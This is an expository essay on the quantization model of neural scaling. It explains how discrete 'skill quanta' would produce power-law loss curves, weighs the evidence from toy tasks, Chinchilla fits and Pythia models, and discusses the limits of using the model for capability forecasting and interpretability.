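# Skill quanta: what they would mean for capability forecasting, interpretability and narrow AI

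## What does the quantization model claim, and how well does it fit measured scaling?

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of why neural networks get better as they grow. In this theory, a network learns a very large number of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, roughly in order of how often they are needed for the training data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) and named the skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. (Engineers also use "quantization" for low-precision arithmetic, which is unrelated.) If the theory is right, one could estimate when a skill will appear, list the modules inside a network, and perhaps build a system with only the skills its job requires.

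A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero. The reducible loss is the part above that floor, which more scale can still remove. Many studies have found that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters and in the amount of training data, so that each tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws.

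Particular abilities often behave differently. On some tasks small models do no better than chance and larger ones do well, with little in between, and it is not obvious how a smooth average can come out of parts like that. The quantization model's answer is that the average runs over a great many small jumps, each too small to show in the total. (Whether individual skills really do arrive suddenly is a separate dispute.)

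### From skills to a power law

Michaud and colleagues state the theory as three hypotheses. The first is that prediction problems such as modelling text break down into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. The second is that well-trained networks should learn the quanta in the same sequence, starting with those that reduce the loss most, so a larger network differs from a smaller one only in having learned more of the sequence. The third is that the quanta's use frequencies, the shares of tokens on which each quantum helps, fall off as a power law along the sequence.

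The best-known candidate for a quantum is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If a document contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later the word "Ada" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace", the word that followed it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form within a short stretch of training in language models of many sizes. A quantum should look like this, but one good example is little evidence about whether everything else a network learns has the same character.

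The scaling law follows from the hypotheses in a few lines. Let the k-th quantum in the sequence have use frequency

p_k = k^-(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes them add up to one. Suppose that on the tokens where a quantum matters, the average loss is b before the network learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

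L(n) = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The remaining sum is the total frequency of everything not yet learned. Replacing it by the integral of k^-(α+1) from n to infinity gives n^-α / α, up to the constant ζ. So

L(n) = L∞ + C n^-α, with L∞ = a and C = (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, for example, doubling the number of quanta removes about a quarter of the reducible loss. The power law does not require a and b to be constant. Michaud and colleagues tried other choices and still got power laws, with a logarithmic correction when rarer quanta start from a higher loss. A more serious simplification is that the sum treats every token as monogenic, meaning that at most one quantum helps predict it. Most real tokens seem to be polygenic, meaning that several quanta help.

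Nobody can count n directly in a language model, so a test has to relate n to quantities that can be measured. One assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters then holds a number of quanta proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^-α. A second assumption, for data, is that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains τ examples that use it, with the same τ for every quantum. A set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned satisfies D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(-α/(α+1)).

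Both assumptions are crude, since there is no reason why learning long addition should take as much room, or as many examples, as learning the capital of Peru. But together they predict, with no free parameter, that if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data is α/(1+α), which is always smaller. The exponent for training time is also α/(1+α) if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. In a single pass over fresh text, training time is proportional to the amount of data.

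### A toy task with known skills

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a task whose skills are known beforehand. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is switched on, which identifies one of 500 subtasks, and the remaining 100 bits carry the problem. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the answer is whether the bits at those positions add up to an even or an odd number. Knowing one subtask's positions doesn't help with another's. The subtask frequencies follow the assumed power law with α = 0.4, so the i-th subtask appears with frequency proportional to i^-1.4.

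Networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons behaved much as the theory predicts. Loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency. Mean loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly, close to a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

The exponents fit less well, even on a task designed to satisfy the hypotheses. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. The network learned rare subtasks faster than expected, and the time to learn a subtask grew as its inverse frequency to the power 0.81 instead of 1. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35, which explains part of the gap. The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was too high at small α, plausibly because the experimenters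 stopped each run when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned everything it could. Without this cut-off, the number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) later gave the toy case a firmer theoretical basis. Its model represents each skill as a separate function whose strength is the product of two trainable numbers. Growth in either number speeds up growth in the other, so a skill's strength rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, following a sigmoid curve whose timing depends on the skill's frequency. From this model, the paper derives scaling exponents of α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data and for training time, with explicit conditions for when each resource is the bottleneck. After calibration on only one skill, the model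 also predicted when a real two-layer network would acquire the next four. The derivation applies at least to plain gradient descent on skills that do not interact, and it does not require skills to be learned instantaneously.

### The exponents of language models

The usual reference point for language models is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to models trained in a single pass over their data:

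L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D.

They reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given 0.34 for parameters, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close, and closer than theories that predict equal exponents. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same results and got 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with an error of 0.02. Brill (2024) quotes both sets of figures in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Given 0.35 for parameters, the model predicts 0.26 for data, which is well outside the error on the new estimate. The model also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but the reanalysis found a larger one.

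| Setting | α | Predicted exponent for data or steps, α/(1+α) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity, training steps | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia language models, training steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, data | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit, data | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The Pythia row comes from a family of open models that Michaud and colleagues examined in the 2023 paper. For these models, the prediction is too high instead of too low. I would not give that row much weight, because a small model's loss late in training also reflects its size. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the theory.

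One reply to the Chinchilla refit draws on research into how networks learn several skills at once. The derivation for training time assumed that a skill one tenth as frequent takes ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, using Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and it began to improve quickly just when the network finished learning the more common one. They call this the Domino effect.

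The optimizer seems to be the cause. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill, whose gradient is small, is always learned slowly. SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. Until the network has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Its gradient then vanishes, and the rare skill gets full-size steps. In simulations, learning time grew as the inverse of frequency under plain gradient descent, but hardly depended on frequency under SignGD once the imbalance was large. Adam fell in between.

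If skills are learned one after another and each takes about the same time, the number learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The reducible loss then falls as the steps to the power -α, the same exponent as for parameters, which is consistent with the measured values of 0.35 and 0.37. But the theory gives a data exponent of α/(1+α) under one kind of training dynamics and α under another, so the ratio of the two exponents is evidence about optimizers and only weak evidence about whether skills are discrete. It is also unclear whether skills in language are learned one at a time. Liu and colleagues saw clearly sequential learning only when skill frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills. Elsewhere the learning curves were smoother and overlapped.

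### Trading parameters against data

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged another defect in the original theory. In practice, a larger network reaches a given loss with less data, so a developer can trade one resource for the other. In the theory, parameters and data each limit the number of quanta a network can learn, and only the lower limit applies, so a larger network gains nothing when data is the bottleneck.

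Michaud returned to the problem in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the resulting joint law as

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where U is the number of unique training tokens. The expression inside the outer bracket is one over the number of quanta learned. With unlimited data only A/N remains and the exponent for parameters is α again; with an unlimited network the exponent for data is α/(1+α). In between, both shortages count.

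The joint quanta law makes a testable prediction that differs from the Chinchilla law's. The Chinchilla law adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so going from 100 million to 400 million tokens must help a small model as much as a large one. Under the quanta law, it helps a large model more. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, going over the same text many times and tuning the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations. Extra data did help larger models more. The researchers then fitted each law to the 15 results with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the five at 400 million. The root-mean-square error was 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.015 for the quanta law, which has one fewer fitted constant. For comparison, the total improvement from the smallest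 model to the largest at 100 million tokens was about 0.28.

A modified law of their own, SoftQ, did better still, with an error of 0.006:

L(N, U) = E + (A·N^-ρ + B·U^(-ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The extra parameter ρ sets how sharply the bottleneck passes from one resource to the other. If the parameters alone would allow a million quanta, and the data alone would too, the network learns half a million when ρ = 1, which is the quanta law. As ρ grows without limit, the number approaches the full million, which is the hard ceiling of the 2023 theory. A smaller ρ makes the two shortages compound more, and at ρ = α the formula becomes a sum of two terms, as in Chinchilla, though the exponents are still tied together. The fit to all 20 points gave ρ = 0.80 and α = 0.14, quite far from the additive case.

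This is the best quantitative result the theory has on language models, and it is a modest one. The extrapolation went from 300 million tokens to 400 million, while leading models train on trillions. Chinchilla's law was designed for a single pass over plentiful data, not for repeated text. The fitted constants are a bigger problem for the skill interpretation. Xu and colleagues also fitted SoftQ to an earlier set of runs by Konwoo Kim and colleagues, which drew on the same pool of web text. The fit was again very good, but α came out at 0.59 instead of 0.14, ρ at 1.45 instead of 0.80, and the floor E at 2.44 instead of 0.31. In the theory, α is a property of the data. Model architecture and training recipe differed somewhat between the two sets, but a fourfold difference in α suggests that grids of runs this small can determine the shape of the curve without determining α, which is supposed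 to describe the skills.

### Other routes to the same curves

Even a perfect fit would not settle whether skills are discrete, because other theories lead to similar curves. Brill's theory addresses why use frequencies should follow a power law, which the quantization model does not explain. It represents all possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points when the same rule handles both. If the links fall at random, the clusters that form are described by percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids seep through porous rock. Near a critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster corresponds to a quantum, and in a space of many dimensions α is 1.

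In this theory, however, a network learns each cluster gradually. A cluster is a function that the network approximates more closely as it devotes more capacity to it. The best allocation spreads capacity over many clusters, so the common ones keep improving while the network starts to learn rarer ones. When clusters are easy to approximate, the exponents are α and α/(1+α), as in the quantization model. When they are hard, the loss depends on how fast each approximation improves, and the number of clusters learned hardly matters. An ordinary network would be near the border between the two cases. Brill has tested the theory only on simulated clusters with a nearest-neighbour method, and it gives a data exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the Chinchilla refit. Still, it shows that a theory can keep a power-law list of skills, and even the same exponents, without assuming that each skill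 is simply present or absent.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains scaling by how far back in a text a model can usefully look, without using a list of skills. The theory uses two measurements. The first is how the uncertainty about the next token depends on context length: with n tokens of context, the gap between the uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^-γ. The second is how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which it does as n^-β. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of a size around P^-1/2, so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use whatever lies within that distance, the reducible loss falls as P^(-γ/(2β)).

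The measured statistics give an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both agree with the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch over most of the range tested. The theory covers scaling with data but not with parameters, and it needs trained models to estimate γ. The distances involved were a few tens of tokens, so it too still needs a test at large scale. It does not rule out quanta, since learning to use longer contexts could itself consist of learning many small skills. But it obtains the exponent from properties of the text, whereas the quantization model has to fit one. The two results correspond to α values of about 0.23 and 0.16 in the quantization model, which could not have been predicted from its three hypotheses.

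## Can the model predict when a capability will appear?

In principle, the quantization model can predict when a capability will appear. If networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, then someone who knows how often a skill would help predict text can work out how large a network must be, and how much text it needs, to learn that skill. Michaud and colleagues suggested this in 2023 in one sentence of their closing discussion but did not try it.

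### The forecasting recipe

Let p be the use frequency of the missing skill. The training set has to contain τ examples of it, so the amount of data required is D = τ/p. The number of parameters depends on the skill's place in the quanta sequence. Because frequencies fall as k^-(α+1), a skill with frequency p sits at a position k proportional to p^(-1/(1+α)), and with equal room for every quantum the network has to grow in proportion to k. The recipe is therefore

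D ∝ 1/p and N ∝ p^(-1/(1+α)).

To set the constants, a forecaster must already know how often at least one skill is used and the scale at which it appears. With α = 0.083, the value from the Pythia models, a skill used a tenth as often as that reference skill needs ten times the data and 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times the parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises about 84-fold. Under the joint law for parameters and data, increasing only one of them would not be enough.

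The answer depends on α, especially for forecasts further ahead. With α = 0.34, the original Chinchilla figure for parameters, the factor for a skill a tenth as frequent is 5.6 instead of 8.4. For a skill a thousand times rarer, it is about 170 instead of 590.

Differences in difficulty distort the forecast further. A skill that takes ten times as many examples to learn as the reference skill needs ten times the data at the same frequency, so an observer could mistake it for a skill that is ten times rarer. A skill's size also affects when it is learned. A network that allocates its parameters where they reduce the loss most would rank skills by frequency times loss saved, divided by the number of parameters each needs. A skill that needs ten times as many parameters as its neighbours would then rank alongside skills a tenth as frequent, and would first appear in a network 8.4 times larger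 than its frequency alone suggests. The effect of frequency on training time is also uncertain. In the toy experiments described above, a skill one tenth as frequent took about 6.5 times as long to learn in one case and only about twice as long in another.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a reliable way to measure p for a skill that no model has yet learned. For four-digit addition, counting strings such as "2534 + 7261 =" would miss the invoices, league tables and census reports in which doing a sum helps to predict the next digit. It would also include sums that recur often enough for a network to memorize them. The method that Michaud and colleagues used to find quanta only sorts tokens that a model already predicts well. Looking for tokens on which a larger model does better than a smaller one would only find skills that the larger model already has. The abilities that people want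 to forecast, such as writing a working exploit for a security flaw, also presumably need many quanta. A forecaster would have to know which ones, and find the frequency of the rarest.

No one appears to have used this method to publish a forecast for a language model. The closest is Nam and colleagues' forecast in a toy setting, but they set the skill frequencies themselves. Researchers could run a fair test on language models by estimating the frequencies with the help of a large model, fitting the constants on the smallest models in the same family, and predicting at which of the middle sizes each skill appears.

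The theory does offer an explanation for why performance on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, rises steadily with scale, while on others it stays flat and then shoots up. It attributes the difference to where a task's quanta lie in the sequence. If a task draws on quanta at positions 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, performance improves in steps while the number of quanta learned grows a hundredfold. If they lie at 10,000, 10,500 and 11,000, all three are learned within a ten per cent increase, and the task seems to be solved at once. A task that rests on a single quantum also jumps. But without an independent way to locate the quanta, this explanation only redescribes curves that have already been measured.

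### Do skills arrive suddenly?

The recipe yields a date only if networks gain a skill at a fairly definite scale. To test this, Michaud and colleagues ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on about ten million tokens of held-out text and recorded the loss on every token. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

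If the hypotheses are true, the tokens with one sharp drop in loss are monogenic, and on polygenic tokens several quanta each reduce the loss a little. (The terms come from genetics, where a trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene and other traits on many.) But any curve fits this description, since a jump counts as one quantum and a smooth decline as many, so the curves alone cannot refute the hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues conceded this. They called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and wrote that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The losses of the Pythia models do not fall into two groups as they do in the toy task, where a network has either solved a subtask or not.

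Sudden jumps on benchmarks are weak evidence for discrete skills, because the scoring can create the jumps. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument with arithmetic. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the test gives credit only if all five are right. Assume also that the tokens are independent, which is only approximately true. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with scale from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Small models then appear to lack the ability altogether, particularly if the test has too few questions to distinguish 3 per cent from zero.

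Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, which earlier work had reported as suddenly acquiring arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also examined the cases of sudden emergence that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent occurred under two metrics that give no partial credit. One requires an exact match, and the other checks only whether the model's top choice is correct.

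Two later papers dispute how much of emergence the choice of metric can explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, with continuous metrics such as the probability given to the correct option. Performance still stayed flat at first and began to rise only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below its threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. These replies show that the choice of metric cannot account for every case, but they don't show that the underlying skills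 are discrete.

In the 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud replies to Schaeffer and colleagues that benchmark curves should be smooth if the answers are polygenic, meaning that each depends on several quanta. Suppose a model has to answer a four-option question with a letter. Once it has learned only that one of the letters A to D comes next, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If it then learns enough to rule out two options, the loss falls to 0.69, and if it learns the fact itself, the loss falls to nearly zero. The loss on this one token falls in three steps, and an average over thousands of questions that depend on different facts will look smooth under any continuous metric. This shows that smooth benchmark curves do not refute quanta, but it gives no reason to believe that quanta exist.

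Most of the evidence therefore came from the tokens with a single sharp drop, and Michaud's own check of these went against the theory. The Pythia curves in the 2023 paper used one training run per model size. Runs differ by chance, because a random seed determines the network's starting parameters and usually the order of the data, so a token may seem to jump only because one run happened to predict it unusually well. Michaud and colleagues had pointed this out in 2023. When Michaud compared several seeds for the 2026 essay, many of the apparent jumps disappeared. But averaging over seeds can also hide real jumps, if each run makes the jump at a slightly different model size. The spread between runs would distinguish the two cases, because with a real jump, some runs should have the skill and others lack it, with few in between.

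Michaud's fallback, the "weak quanta hypothesis", drops the requirement that everything a network learns arrive in a jump. A network's abilities could still divide into many parts whose frequencies of use follow a power law, but each part would improve over a range of scales. Much of the scaling theory would still hold, as Nam and colleagues show with a model in which skills grow along a sigmoid curve. Forecasting would suffer more, because the recipe would give the middle of a transition instead of a threshold, and nobody has measured how wide that transition is. For a dangerous ability, the early part of the transition may be the part that matters.

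Some sudden learning may not show up even in the loss on individual tokens. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used a method called POLCA to look for it. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension per parameter. POLCA finds a few dozen directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply and calculates how much movement along each one contributes to the change in each token's loss. It then groups tokens whose loss changes along a direction follow a similar pattern over training. If a token depends on two skills, this can reveal two separate breakthroughs even when the token's total loss declines smoothly.

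In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, about half the tokens involved a carry. With POLCA, that share rose to 97 per cent, and more than a third of the groups had a breakthrough when the overall loss was already flat. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

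This is the most direct support for the polygenic account, though the models had only three layers. A sudden change along one direction also does not necessarily mean a sudden gain in ability. Kangaslahti and colleagues found pairs of groups that mirrored each other, one improving along a direction while the other got worse. Before grouping, they discarded the tokens whose loss rose along a direction, which was nearly half of them in the addition task. The method also needs frequent snapshots of a training run, so it can find a breakthrough only after it has happened.

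### Do all models learn in the same order?

Even if skills are not learned suddenly, a forecaster might be able to predict which skill a model will acquire next if models acquire them in a stable order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for such an order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using ten openly available models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks. Most of the composites were chains of simple operations, such as turning "run" into its "-ing" form and capitalising it to give "RUNNING". They tested about 20 snapshots of each model, taken no later than one trillion tokens into training, and noted when accuracy on each task first passed 80 per cent.

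The models learned the tasks in much the same order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Copying came early, then changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, with harder and composite tasks at the end. In 54 of 76 composite cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. This count includes ties, which are common with only 20 snapshots. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. All 3 involved picking out the first letter of a text.

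The result depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached 50 or 80 per cent of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold is also biased. Any model reaches 80 per cent late on hard tasks, and the tasks on which it never does tie for last place, so models that fail at the same tasks get similar rankings. Part of the correlation may arise because the same tasks are hard for all the models, rather than because the models learn in the same sequence.

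Liu and colleagues also predicted learning curves. For each task, they extracted a function vector, an average of the network's internal activity while it performs the task correctly. They then hid one composite task's curve and estimated it from the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Over 26 composite tasks, the predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R²), depending on the model. When the estimates used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so a composite task's timing does not follow from its components alone. This is impressive evidence that related skills develop together, but it isn't a forecast of a new capability, because the vectors come from a model that can already do the task and the other tasks' curves come from the same completed run.

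The study supports the quantization model's prediction that models learn skills in a stable order. It did not measure how often the training data calls for any of the skills, so it leaves open whether frequency of use causes that order. One comparison suggests that frequency is at most part of the cause. Amber and Crystal, two models with seven billion parameters, learned skills in similar orders (a correlation of 0.87), even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's very different mixture included a lot of code. Perhaps the relative frequencies of such elementary skills are similar in both mixtures. Or the order may come from the difficulty of the skills and their dependence on one another, in which case counting examples would not predict it.

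### What a loss curve cannot reveal

Even a perfect forecast of the loss leaves room for missing skills. Michaud's 2026 essay considers a model that for some reason never learns every M-th quantum in the sequence. The missing quanta have frequencies p_M, p_2M, p_3M and so on, which add up to exactly M^-(α+1). On those tokens the loss stays at b forever instead of falling to a. Among the remaining quanta, the total frequency of those not yet learned still falls as n^-α, only reduced by the factor 1 − 1/M. The loss therefore becomes

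L(n) = a + (b − a) · M^-(α+1) + (1 − 1/M) · C n^-α,

where n is the position reached in the sequence. The exponent is unchanged and the curve merely levels off higher.

With α = 0.34, missing every hundredth skill raises a model's loss floor by 0.2 per cent of the gap between b and a. Researchers could not detect this increase, because they do not know the true floor for text and estimate it from the same loss curve. Loss can therefore follow its scaling law for years while models remain permanently unable to do certain things, and the curve does not show which things.

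Architecture is one possible reason for such gaps. Transformers, the standard design, have trouble with state tracking, or following something that changes step by step over a long input. Recurrent layers can do this because they keep a running memory of the text, but they are worse at recalling details exactly. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in a model with seven billion parameters and extended the quantization model to explain the results. In this extension, an architecture can express each skill with probability 1 − ε. It may still approximate a skill it can't express, using something like a large lookup table, but this requires more parameters or more examples, or leaves a higher loss. The exponents are the same for every architecture. Greater expressive power lowers the whole loss curve, but it lowers the floor only if inexpressible skills can never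 be learned fully.

The hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3, a closely matched transformer, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. In smaller controlled runs, Merrill and colleagues found a clear advantage in data efficiency and no clear difference in the floor. In the extended theory, these results fit best with skills that a transformer can learn but needs more examples to learn than a hybrid does. A forecast calibrated on transformers would therefore predict that those skills appear later in a hybrid than they actually do.

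The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the hybrid's advantage. The clear result on data efficiency came from fits in which the researchers set the exponents equal in advance. When they let the exponents vary, the error ranges were too wide to tell the architectures apart. A variant of the recurrent layer that is in theory less expressive also scaled about equally well, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with their account.

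### Progress outside pretraining

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code or giving helpful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is unaffected by reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, roughly 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

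The recipe has no term for reinforcement learning. A skill that is rare in web text may come up in every exercise of a reinforcement learning run, and then its frequency in the pretraining data, p, does not determine when a model acquires it. Better algorithms cause a similar problem by reducing the examples or parameters that a skill requires, so constants fitted to last year's models no longer hold. A forecaster who measured every use frequency correctly but considered only the scale of pretraining would tend to expect abilities later than they arrive.

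## Can a network be taken apart into its skills?

Researchers would need to know a skill's place in the quanta sequence to forecast it, but to explain a network they have to find the skill inside it. Michaud and colleagues argued in 2023 that, if their hypotheses hold, listing all of a network's quanta would amount to understanding the network. Researchers could perhaps translate each quantum into something like code, study the code, and eventually run it instead of the network.

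Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, has similar aims and relies on two of the same assumptions. The first, decomposability, is that a network consists of parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. The second, universality, is that similar parts recur in models of different sizes. The quantization model further implies that if scale only extends the sequence of quanta, a catalogue made from a small model remains valid for a larger one and only needs new entries.

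### Sorting tokens by their gradients

The 2023 paper makes a first attempt at such a catalogue, using a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients. The gradient for a token lists, for each parameter, how the loss on that token would change if the parameter changed slightly. If a network uses the same module to predict two tokens, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions.

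Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, and chose 10,000 tokens that it had predicted with a probability above 90 per cent. They chose these tokens because a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong, and because they expected easy tokens to be monogenic more often. They computed a gradient for each token and the angle θ between each pair of gradients. They defined the similarity of two tokens as 1 − θ/π, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the tokens into 400 groups of similar tokens.

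Many of the groups made sense. One contained cases of continuing a numerical sequence, with many different numbers as the answer, so its members shared a rule and not just an output. Another contained line breaks in text with lines of roughly equal width. Most groups repeated the same token, though the model usually predicted it for one recognisable reason, and some had no evident theme. The researchers had also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier passage, partly because early trials grouped them badly. This omission is awkward because the theory's best example, the induction head, does this kind of copying.

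The group sizes can be used to test the theory. If use frequencies follow a power law with the α of 0.083 measured on the Pythia models, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of about -1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of -1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. That range covers any α between about 0.04 and 0.44, so the theory was very unlikely to fail the test. When they ran the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was -1.4, they got about -1.1. If the method also makes slopes too shallow on language, the true slope is further from the prediction than -1.24. The 10,000 tokens were also hand-picked and easy, so they are not a fair sample of how often a network uses its skills.

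Putting each token in exactly one group is a strong restriction, because most tokens seem to be polygenic. Suppose each prediction draws equally on ten skills whose gradients are perpendicular. Two tokens with one skill in common then have a similarity of 0.53, against 0.50 for two unrelated tokens. In a noisy model the shared skill would be very hard to detect, and even if the algorithm detected it, it would have to group each token by one skill and ignore the other nine. Even a perfect grouping would only provide examples of what the network can do, and researchers would still have to find out how the network does it.

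### Features and skills

Most attempts to take networks apart have looked for features rather than skills. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features lie along directions that are nearly, rather than exactly, perpendicular. This makes room for many more features, but each neuron then takes part in several. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

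A quantum is a skill, such as working out a golfer's score, while a feature is something like "this passage is about golf". A quantum would be closer to a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, and a single circuit can use many features.

One result from autoencoders does, however, resemble what the quantization model predicts. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on one of the company's Claude models. The larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts, and a concept was likely to have its own feature once its frequency reached about one divided by the number of features in use. The quantization model gives nearly the same relationship when α is small, because the n-th quantum then has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. But an autoencoder with a limited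 number of features reduces its error most by covering common concepts, whatever order the network learned them in, so the pattern may come from how autoencoders are trained rather than from how the network learned.

Feature splitting is a worse problem for anyone who wants a complete list. As the dictionary grows, an autoencoder often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. At the extreme, it could learn a separate feature for every passage in its training data. The number of features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and there is no clear point at which the list is complete.

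Some researchers now doubt that networks need untangling. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were interpretable after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends the argument to language models.

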